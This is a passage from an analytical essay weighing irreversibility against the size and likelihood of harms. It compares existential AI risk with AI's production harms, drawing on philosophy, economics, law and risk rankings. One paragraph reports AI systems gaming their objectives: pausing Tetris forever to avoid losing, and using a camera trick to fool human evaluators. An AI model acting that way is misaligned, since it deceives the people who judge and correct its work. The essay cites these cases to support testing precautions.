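This is a good reason for someone who only wants to prevent existential catastrophe to give AI's emissions low priority. But nobody knows whether a given AI safety project reduces the risk by a thousandth, by much less, or not at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar does more good when spent on particular threats or on underlying risk factors. The reply is also weaker when applied to raters, because better training is cheap and the companies that would pay for it are already building the systems in question.

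### What evidence would show that accumulation matters?

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that her hypothesis needs computer simulations, ways to measure how risks combine, and warning thresholds. Simulations would be more convincing if they also predicted past crises, including the ones that societies survived. A model that left out reform and resistance would probably predict far too many collapses.

Recovery times would also be useful evidence, because systems close to a tipping point often take longer to recover from small shocks. The case that harms are accumulating would be stronger if power grids or local governments took longer and longer to recover from similar storms as data centers expanded, and researchers could rule out other causes. It would be weaker if recovery times stayed the same or got shorter.

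The claim about raters would be much easier to test. A company could give a randomly chosen group of raters more time and better training, then train one model on their ratings and an otherwise identical model on the other raters' ratings. It could then compare how often the two models deceive users or ignore instructions.

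## Does irreversibility justify putting a harm first?

Irreversibility alone doesn't justify putting a harm first. It is a good reason to act before the harm happens, since nobody can repair the damage afterward, and it often makes the harm much larger. But step 3 of the argument from reversibility is the stronger claim that people should deal with irrecoverable harms before recoverable ones. The right order also depends on how large and how likely each harm is, and on what an extra dollar could do about it.

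### Learning from mistakes

Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that people can't learn from an extinction by trial and error. In his 2013 paper, he adds that they would have to foresee such a danger, win support for acting against something that has never happened, and get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time." He doubts that many institutions can work like this, and warns that clumsy attempts could do more harm than good. Officials might use a speculative threat to justify military aggression, expensive security agencies or limits on civil liberties.

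The permanence of extinction is a strong reason to work on extinction risks before anything goes wrong, but a weaker reason to put them ahead of all other problems. A city has to build its flood defenses before the flood, but if the rainy season is six months away, it can fix the water mains first. Work on AI risk can't wait if a year's delay would make a catastrophe noticeably more likely. Many people in the field think it would, because AI is improving so quickly, but that claim about timing doesn't follow from the permanence of extinction.

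People can also learn from smaller failures. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point to near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence about disasters that have never happened. They also describe harmless cases of AI systems doing things their designers didn't intend. One paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used a camera trick to convince human evaluators that a robot hand was completing its task. Researchers can test precautions on systems like these, though a precaution that works on a weak system may fail on a much stronger one.

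### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for treating extinction as a special case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to say that the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater. His reason is that civilization began only a few thousand years ago and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction would prevent nearly all of civilization's possible history.

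With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million. If we count only those deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to extinction. But if the survivors of the first war would rebuild, extinction also prevents the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's estimate, which makes the second step more than a million times as bad as the first.

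The comparison depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. Suppose that probability is *q*, and the future is worth *V*, which is so large that the deaths themselves hardly affect the sum. A war that kills 99% of people then causes an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*V*, and killing the survivors as well adds *qV*. The second loss is larger only if *q* is more than one half. If the survivors would probably never rebuild, the deaths of the first 99% account for most of the loss.

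Parfit's comparison is therefore good support for the idea that it matters a great deal whether humanity can recover. But someone who counts all the future lives that a permanent collapse would prevent has already counted its permanence. If they also gave the collapse extra priority for being irreversible, they would be counting its permanence twice.

Not everyone thinks it is a loss if future people never exist. Bostrom mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Others object to extinction without adding up future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. On this view, permanence matters in its own right, because a project can resume after a bad century but not after all its participants have died. It is hard to say how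 much this loyalty should count against a living worker's illness, and Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ substantially about how much priority existential risk deserves.

How much the far future counts also depends on discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calculates that a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a discount rate of 2%, and about $2 at 4%. People who accept Parfit's comparison generally refuse to discount lives this way. Anyone who does discount them will also give very little weight to lasting climate damage, such as higher sea levels in the year 3000.

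Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on the value of future lives. They object that this argument "overshoots", because it would also justify imposing extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Relying mainly on Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster kills at least 5 billion people at 17% or more over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

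Cutting that 1% by a hundredth of its size would save about 34,000 American lives in expectation, while air pollution from data centers' electricity and generators could kill 4,000 to 13,000 Americans over ten years. However, the estimate of pollution deaths rests on much better evidence, and engineers know how to prevent many of them, while nobody knows what it would cost to reduce the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth. Shulman and Thornley's argument also doesn't depend on irreversibility. A disaster that killed 5 billion people could leave more than 3 billion survivors, and preventing it would be just as worthwhile for people alive today even if humanity were certain to recover.

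### The value of waiting to learn

Another reason to be careful with irreversible decisions is what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open. In *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can make an irreversible development less attractive. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

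An invented example shows why. Suppose a county can drain a wetland and earn 5 from the land right away. Later it will either gain 20 more or lose 30, with equal chances, depending on how much the wetland was protecting the town from floods. Nobody can restore the wetland once it is dry. The county can drain it now, never drain it, or wait until a study has shown which outcome to expect:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
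|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 5 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 | 0 |
| Never drain | – | 0 |
| Wait for the study, then drain only if the news is good | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 | 10 |

An analyst who compared only the first two choices would think the county's decision made no difference. By waiting, the county gives up the early 5 but avoids any chance of losing 30.

The gain from waiting comes from learning. If the county waited without learning anything, it would face the same gamble later without the early 5. That gamble is worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = −5, so the county would decline it and end up with 0. If the study is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 5, and at 60% it is worth nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the uncertainty.

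The example also depends on irreversibility. If the county could restore the wetland for free as soon as it got bad news, it should drain the wetland now, which would be worth 5 + ½ × 20 = 15. Uncertainty matters too. Pindyck imagines that people know exactly how much they would value a wilderness, and a resort in its place, in each of the next 200 years. They could then choose the better one and never regret it, even though building the resort is permanent.

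Waiting can still be a mistake when the outcome is uncertain. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes means missing the chance to act. If draining the wetland earned 16 right away instead of 5, draining it now would be worth 11, slightly more than waiting.

Bostrom applies option value to humanity as a whole. People may be badly mistaken about what a good future would look like, so he thinks they should preserve their ability to find out and to change course. Extinction would end that ability and every other human choice, including those about the climate and working conditions.

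Option value is a reason to postpone irreversible acts, but it doesn't determine which cause a foundation should fund. It may be a reason to delay a powerful AI system until researchers understand it better, but it may equally be a reason to stop pumping an aquifer before the clay compacts, or to put off building a gas plant until it is clearer how much electricity AI will need. Critics who want early action on production harms can therefore use the same argument as people who worry about extinction.

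The evidence on how much option value matters in practice is thin. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay, on average, for cleaner water.

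### When prevention is irreversible too

Spending to prevent a harm can also be irreversible. If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke and the pollution later turns out to be harmless, the company can't get its money back. Pindyck explains that irreversible spending favors waiting, while irreversible pollution favors acting early.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and stops emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will find out whether the damage from then on is $10 or $30, with equal chances, and the discount rate is 4%. If the choice is between adopting the policy now and never adopting it, adopting it is better by $0.5 billion. But the government can also wait ten years and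 adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be high. The best choice then depends on how quickly the pollutant disappears:

| Share of the pollutant that disappears each year | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait ten years | $0.087 billion |
| 1% | Act now | $0.162 billion |
| 0.5% | Act now | $0.328 billion |

The last row applies Pindyck's formula to the rate he considers realistic for greenhouse gases, although carbon dioxide doesn't really leave the air at a constant rate.

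These results support a modest version of step 3. If two pollutants are otherwise alike, action on the one that disappears faster can wait longer. But other assumptions can easily matter more. If the damage might turn out to be either zero or $40 a ton, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $0.341 billion even when only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year, because the government avoids spending $2 billion on something that may prove harmless.

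Greater scientific uncertainty is not always a reason to act sooner, even against lasting damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only under fairly restrictive conditions, which depend on people's attitudes to risk. Sunstein contrasts two approaches, "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". He cites a finding from 2000 that delaying emissions cuts by ten years would cost very little, but he observed in 2008 that support for waiting on climate change was shrinking every year.

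Efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe can also cause irreversible harm. If a long pause in AI development delayed a cure for a disease, the deaths in the meantime would be permanent. The pause may still be justified, but deciding that requires comparing two irreversible losses, and step 3 provides no way to do that.

### A beetle and a famine

Suppose an obscure species of beetle lives in a single valley, and nothing else depends on it. Its extinction would be permanent. A ten-year famine would be far worse, but a country could recover from it, because harvests and eventually the population would return. If irreversible harms always came first, a government that could afford to address only one of these would have to save the beetle rather than feed people.

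If a defender counts the famine as irreversible too, because its deaths are permanent, then many production harms are also irreversible, and step 3 no longer puts existential catastrophe ahead of them.

The defender could instead claim only that irreversibility breaks ties between harms that are otherwise equally bad, or that it justifies paying a premium to avoid a harm, which Sunstein connects with option value. Both ideas are reasonable. But extinction and a polluted river are far from equally bad, and nobody can tell how large a premium is worth paying without first knowing how bad the harm is.

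To compare two causes, a donor has to estimate how much harm a grant would prevent. A simple formula is the size of the harm, times its probability, times the share of it that the grant would prevent. Suppose a permanent loss of 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a temporary loss of 10 is certain. A grant could prevent a tenth of either. It would then achieve

100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01

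if the donor spent it on the permanent loss, and

10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1

if the donor spent it on the temporary one. The permanent loss would have to be more than 100 times as large to deserve the grant. Human extinction could easily be that much worse than a temporary harm, but in that case it deserves the grant because of its size.

Bostrom also refuses to rank risks by their worst outcome alone. Under the maximin rule, people should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. But some risk of extinction remains whatever they do, so the worst case is always extinction. Bostrom remarks that by this rule everyone ought to start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he finds implausible.

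### Can a repairable harm wait?

Step 3 also encourages the thought that people don't need to deal with a harm now if they can repair it later. A second invented example shows how expensive waiting can be. A harm costs its victims 1 a year. Repairing it costs 5 today, but the cost rises by 7% a year and reaches 9.8 after ten years. If nobody has repaired it by then, it becomes permanent and does a further 40 in damage.

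| | Repair now | Wait, repair 90% likely | Wait, repair 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm over ten years | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of repair | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| Expected damage if nobody repairs it | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| **Total** | **5** | **about 23** | **about 41** |

Even if the later repair were certain, waiting would cost 10 + 9.8 = 19.8, almost four times as much as acting now. Discounting future costs at 4% a year lowers the totals for waiting to about 17 and 29, still far more than the 5 for acting now.

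Waiting to repair a harm would do no damage if the victims lost nothing in the meantime and the later repair was certain and no more expensive. Water that a data center takes from a full river comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Untreated psychological injuries and air pollution do not, because people lose years of health or die during the delay.

Some people hope that AI will make repairs cheaper. Loi and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh its energy costs. They ask what happens if those benefits come too late, or if AI helps with energy but not with local water shortages. Even if Hassabis is right and AI lowers the later repair cost in the example from 9.8 to 1, waiting with a 90% chance of repair still costs 10 + 0.9 + 4 = 14.9, because cheaper repairs in ten years don't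 help people before then.

Waiting could still be the right choice if spending the 5 elsewhere did enough good. The benefits would have to be worth at least 23 when the later repair is 90% likely, and at least 41 when it is 30% likely, or roughly 5 to 8 times the amount spent. If Bostrom's estimates are even roughly right, an effective project to reduce existential risk would do far better than that. But a project that had no effect on the risk would achieve nothing, and it is often hard to tell whether a donor is funding an effective one.

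The catastrophe project must also be more urgent than the repair. If the project would work just as well next year, the donor should pay for the repair first and fund the project afterward, provided the money will still be available. Somebody also has to spend the 5 on preventing catastrophe, because a company that skips the repair and keeps the money as profit does not reduce the risk of extinction.

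### Does being able to repair a harm make it acceptable?

The comparison so far has added harms up, but people who believe in strong individual rights object that some harms are wrong even when they lead to less harm overall. If a man takes his neighbor's car without asking and returns it undamaged with a full tank, he has restored the earlier state, but he still had no right to take it. Similarly, being able to pay for a worker's therapy doesn't entitle a company to make her ill.

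Loi and colleagues argue that in rights-based ethics, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, even if dignity and justice are hard to express as numbers.

Not every production harm violates somebody's rights. A moderator who understood the risks and had other good job offers may have freely accepted them. Withholding wages is a clearer violation, and so is polluting the air of people who never agreed to it and can't easily move away. Carbon emissions are a harder case, because almost everyone causes some and nobody can identify the victims.

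Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can agree with much of this. They can count a broken promise or a loss of trust as a bad result, and they can support firm rules against harming people, because a company that decides when harm is justified will tend to decide in its own favor. But they don't treat these rules as absolute. Suppose $1 million could protect either ten people from an injury caused by a company or a hundred people from an equally bad injury caused by nature. A consequentialist would normally protect the hundred, since each of them would suffer as much as each of the ten. And if rights matter, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would violate far more rights than any data center does.

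The dispute is partly about whether it is worse to cause a harm than to let an equal one happen. Many people who think it is worse still accept that rights can give way when enough is at stake, and preventing human extinction is an obvious candidate. Even then, whoever causes the harm may owe the victims something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think the hiker did nothing wrong but should pay for the furniture. So even if an AI company had to injure some workers to prevent a catastrophe, it would still owe them treatment and compensation.

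### Donors and companies

The rights-based objection has much less force against a donor who hasn't harmed anyone. A donor choosing whether to spend $1 million on therapy for former moderators or on AI risk research violates nobody's rights either way. Bostrom recommends maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, for choices like this, when people act "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole." A donor who accepts his estimates can reasonably fund the research, while one who doubts the research will achieve anything can reasonably pay for the therapy.

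Unlike the donor, a company that causes the harm can stop causing it. If its gas turbines pollute a town, it can install better equipment, run fewer turbines or build the data center more slowly. It can pay for this from the data center's earnings, without cutting its safety research budget. Someone who damages a stranger's bicycle owes the stranger a repair, even if the money would do more good at a malaria charity.

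A defender could object that a careful company would fall behind careless rivals if it alone paid these costs, which might make a catastrophe more likely. The danger is real, but these costs are often small compared with the cost of a data center, and governments could require every company in their territory to pay them. Competitors in other countries might still avoid the expense.

Governments are sometimes in the company's position and sometimes in the donor's. Mississippi shared responsibility for the pollution from the turbines in Southaven when it allowed them to run without ordinary operating permits, and it can't justify that pollution to the people who breathe it by saying that extinction would be worse. A government dividing its research budget between pandemics, AI risk and clean energy is closer to a donor, and may reasonably ask where the money will do the most good.

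It is harder to say what a foundation owes the people an AI company has harmed if its money comes from shares in that company. The foundation may not have injured anyone itself, but its shares would probably be worth less if the company had paid for all the damage it caused. That gives the foundation some reason to spend part of its money on those people, even if it thinks research on extinction risk would do more good per dollar.

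## How do law and risk standards treat irreversible harm?

Most laws and risk standards treat irreversibility as a reason to act sooner, but rarely as enough to decide which harm comes first. Many also judge whether a harm is irreversible for a particular person, river or species, rather than for humanity as a whole. This raises the priority of some harms from producing AI, including untreated psychological injuries, even though humanity can easily survive them.

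### The UN's test for companies

The United Nations endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They aren't a treaty, but they describe the conduct expected of every company, even where national law requires less. A company should prevent harm its business might cause and remedy harm it has already caused. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable."

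Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character. In a 2012 interpretive guide, the United Nations defines *irremediability* as any limit on the ability to return victims to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. Financial compensation counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can do this. A harm is therefore irremediable to roughly the extent that its victims can't recover from it, however well everyone else is doing.

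Suppose a company discovers that a moderator who worked on its products has untreated PTSD, and that 100 data workers, whose rate is $15 an hour, each work three hours a week unpaid.

| | Untreated moderator | Unpaid wages |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Serious illness | $2,340 a year each |
| Scope | One person | 100 people |
| Can the company restore the victims? | Treatment may restore her health, but not the years of illness | Almost entirely, with back pay and interest |
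| What does delay do? | Adds to the years she loses | Usually little, unless someone can't pay for rent or medicine |

The moderator comes first, although the unpaid wages affect more people and add up to $234,000 a year. Therapy can still work years after an injury, so delay doesn't necessarily make her illness incurable, but she can't get back the time she spends ill. If some of the unpaid workers were about to lose their homes, their wages would be urgent for the same reason. The company should still pay all of them, because Principle 24 only sets an order for harms that a company can't address at the same time. A large company can usually afford therapy and a payroll correction in the same month.

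The same test can support people who worry about extinction. Ordinary risk assessment combines severity with probability, but the interpretive guide gives severity the most weight for human rights. A developer that believed its models could kill everyone would have to put that danger at or near the top of its list of risks, even if it thought the probability was low.

That would not excuse the developer from treating the moderator, because under the guide a benefit in one area can't cancel a harm to human rights in another.

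Outsourcing makes it harder to establish who must provide a remedy. Under the Guiding Principles, a company must help provide one if it caused or contributed to the harm. If the harm is only linked to its products through a supplier, the company should use its influence over the supplier but doesn't have to provide the remedy. The guide gives the example of a company alleged to have contributed to harm by changing its requirements at the last minute without adjusting deadlines or prices. By analogy, a technology company that sets punishing quotas for a contractor's moderators has probably contributed to their injuries, while one that only buys the service can more easily deny having contributed.

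### Due diligence in the OECD and the EU

The Guiding Principles don't explicitly mention the environment in their rules on due diligence, the process by which companies look for harm and deal with it. UNDP (2023), the UN's development agency, argues in a draft guide that companies should include environmental harm anyway, because UN member states recognized a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022.

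The OECD's 2018 guidance on due diligence covers both people and the environment. Under it, companies use the same three measures of severity, together with likelihood, to decide what to address first. For environmental damage, the third measure is how far the place can be restored to its earlier condition. On that measure, a compacted aquifer would rank as much more severe than a river that drops in August and refills in November.

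The EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive puts a similar test into law. Its definition of a severe impact includes irreversibility and limits on restoring people or the environment "within a reasonable period of time". This time condition matters for carbon dioxide, which takes many thousands of years to leave the air naturally, and for a moderator who might take ten years to recover.

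Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 kept severity and likelihood as the basis for setting priorities but made the directive much narrower. From July 2029, it will apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover. It will also apply to foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover, which should include the largest American technology companies. The amendments removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, which was the part that dealt most directly with emissions. The directive can still cover excessive water use and air pollution if they harm people's health or deny them drinking water. It therefore does more to address a data center's local damage than its carbon, which lasts far longer.

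### "Serious or irreversible damage"

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The UN climate convention of the same year contains a similar principle.

The principle covers "serious or irreversible" damage, so serious damage can justify early action even if it is reversible. Both a ten-year drought and the loss of a species would qualify. The principle doesn't rank serious damage against irreversible damage. It only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and it leaves them to decide how much to spend.

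Governments hardly need the Rio principle to justify cutting carbon dioxide emissions, because scientists understand the gas's warming effect so well. The principle is more useful for a small aquifer that might compact when a data center arrives. People who fear an AI catastrophe can make a similar argument for taking precautions against a permanent loss before anyone can prove that it is coming. But the Rio principle covers environmental damage, and its requirement that measures be cost-effective would be hard to apply to AI safety projects whose effects nobody can yet estimate.

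The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has linked irreversibility to the limits of legal remedies. In a 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube, it called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change, it said that a state that breaks its obligations may have to make restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation. The court's examples were rebuilding damaged infrastructure and restoring ecosystems and biodiversity. If restitution is materially impossible, as it would be for an island that had disappeared, the state must pay compensation instead.

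The opinion isn't binding, and it concerns states, not companies. But the court said that a state can be responsible if it fails to take proper care in regulating private emissions. That could apply to a government that let developers build gas plants for data centers without seriously trying to limit their carbon emissions. Anyone seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the state's conduct and the damage. This link would be hard to show for a whole country's emissions and far harder for one data center's.

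### Irreparable harm in court

Lawsuits often take years, and what the plaintiff wants to protect may be gone before they end. A judge can therefore issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the disputed activity until the court decides the case. In the United States, a plaintiff must normally show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer *irreparable harm* without the order. The judge also considers the harm to the other side and the public interest.

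Courts usually consider harm irreparable if money paid after the trial would not be an adequate remedy. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary loss of income that an employee can later recover usually doesn't qualify. A data worker who asked for an injunction over unpaid waiting time would probably fail, even if the employer plainly owed the money. A moderator seeking immediate treatment would have a better argument, because damages paid five years later couldn't undo the illness suffered in the meantime.

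Environmental plaintiffs often find this part of the test easier to meet. In *Amoco v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court said that money can seldom remedy environmental injury adequately, and that such injury is often permanent or long-lasting. Yet it refused to stop oil companies from exploring off the coast of Alaska, because the exploration was unlikely to harm the fish and wildlife that local people depended on, and stopping it would have cost the companies about $70 million that they could never recover.

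*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned whether naval sonar was harming whales and other marine mammals. The US Supreme Court held that even if the harm was irreparable, the public interest in realistic training for sailors outweighed it. American judges thus require a plaintiff to show irreparable harm before granting an injunction, but they can still deny one after that showing.

xAI's reply to the lawsuit over its gas turbines, that shutting them down would cause catastrophic harm to its AI services, is an appeal to this kind of balancing. Lost revenue is normally something that money can repair, although the groups that sued could hardly reimburse a data center if they lost at trial. For people who live nearby, cleaner air next year wouldn't make up for a fatal illness this year.

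### Rankings of AI risks

Experts who rank AI's risks don't always give irreversibility much weight. In a survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, the five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. Environmental harm was not among them. But the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical countermeasures, which tied it with weapons and dangerous capabilities for the highest chance of any risk.

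PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the figure for environmental harm without countermeasures at 17%. If that is right, the experts expected countermeasures to help less there than against dangerous capabilities, where the estimated chance fell from 21.5% to 12% with countermeasures. The article also names the wrong risk as the panel's most common concern, so its figures may also be wrong.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. People who specialize in a risk may also be unusually worried about it.

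The survey's severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm. It mentions reversibility only for environmental damage. Minor, reversible damage is at the lowest level. Irreversible damage to habitats and the extinction of a species are at the fourth, and the fifth is for devastation across a continent or global ecological collapse. A permanent loss therefore reaches the top level only if it is also very large.

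For physical harm, the top level covers both more than a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity, so it doesn't separate recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones. The argument from reversibility depends on that distinction. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached. An expert could therefore rate environmental harm as catastrophic because of a $100 billion loss, without expecting any lasting damage to nature.

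MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that most established risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable" and require action. That judgment is based on size and probability, so it would apply equally to a reversible catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which countermeasures work best or what they cost, so a donor can't tell from their ranking where the next dollar would do the most good.

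Some panel members considered irreversibility. One, asked for three top concerns, chose overreliance on AI, dangerous capabilities, and conflicts between AI systems' goals and human values because they seemed hard to prevent and potentially irreversible. This panelist left out risks that people would probably bring under control. Another chose environmental harm, partly because it was already severe and nobody seemed likely to tackle it in the current political climate. Neither approach is unreasonable, but the second depends on whether people will repair the damage, and the first panelist might have agreed if they had shared the second panelist's pessimism.

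Khan and Prithula rank environmental harm as the most irreversible, but their categories are too broad for the order to mean much. Physical and medical harm ranks third, below damage to infrastructure such as bridges and dams, even though it includes death as well as minor injuries. They explain that a bridge collapse can be partly irreversible because people may die, but those deaths seem to belong in the medical category.

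The ranking table also appears to have errors. The notes beside several categories describe other categories. For example, the note beside psychological harm is about bailouts and corporate restructuring, while a note about trauma lasting for years appears beside digital harm. The same mistake may explain why psychological harm is listed as lasting a short to medium time. A ranking would be more useful if several people independently rated specific harms over a stated period.

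In their survey of ethical theories, Khan and Prithula find that reversibility is central for utilitarians, who care about the total suffering a harm causes, but minor in rights-based ethics. People may therefore agree on every fact about recovery and still disagree about the priority of production harms.

### The EU's code of practice for AI

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models, requires developers to look for *systemic risks*. One characteristic that can help identify such a risk is irreversibility, meaning that its effects would be permanent or take extraordinary effort to repair. Others include how fast the harm would spread and whether it could set off further harms.

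Irreversibility helps qualify a risk as systemic, but it isn't sufficient, because the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions the environment among the other risks to society that they should consider.

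An AI system that helped someone destroy an ecosystem could qualify. Most production harms, including emissions and injuries to data workers, probably don't, because they depend little on what a model can do. Developers must document how much energy they use to train a model, but neither that requirement nor the code obliges them to use less.

A large AI company could therefore fall under two sets of EU rules that both refer to irreversible harm. This criterion will lead it to focus mostly on dangers such as losing control of an AI system when it assesses its models under the code, and on cases such as an untreated worker or a ruined aquifer when it examines its suppliers and data centers under the due diligence directive. The company has to do both assessments, even if one seems more important.
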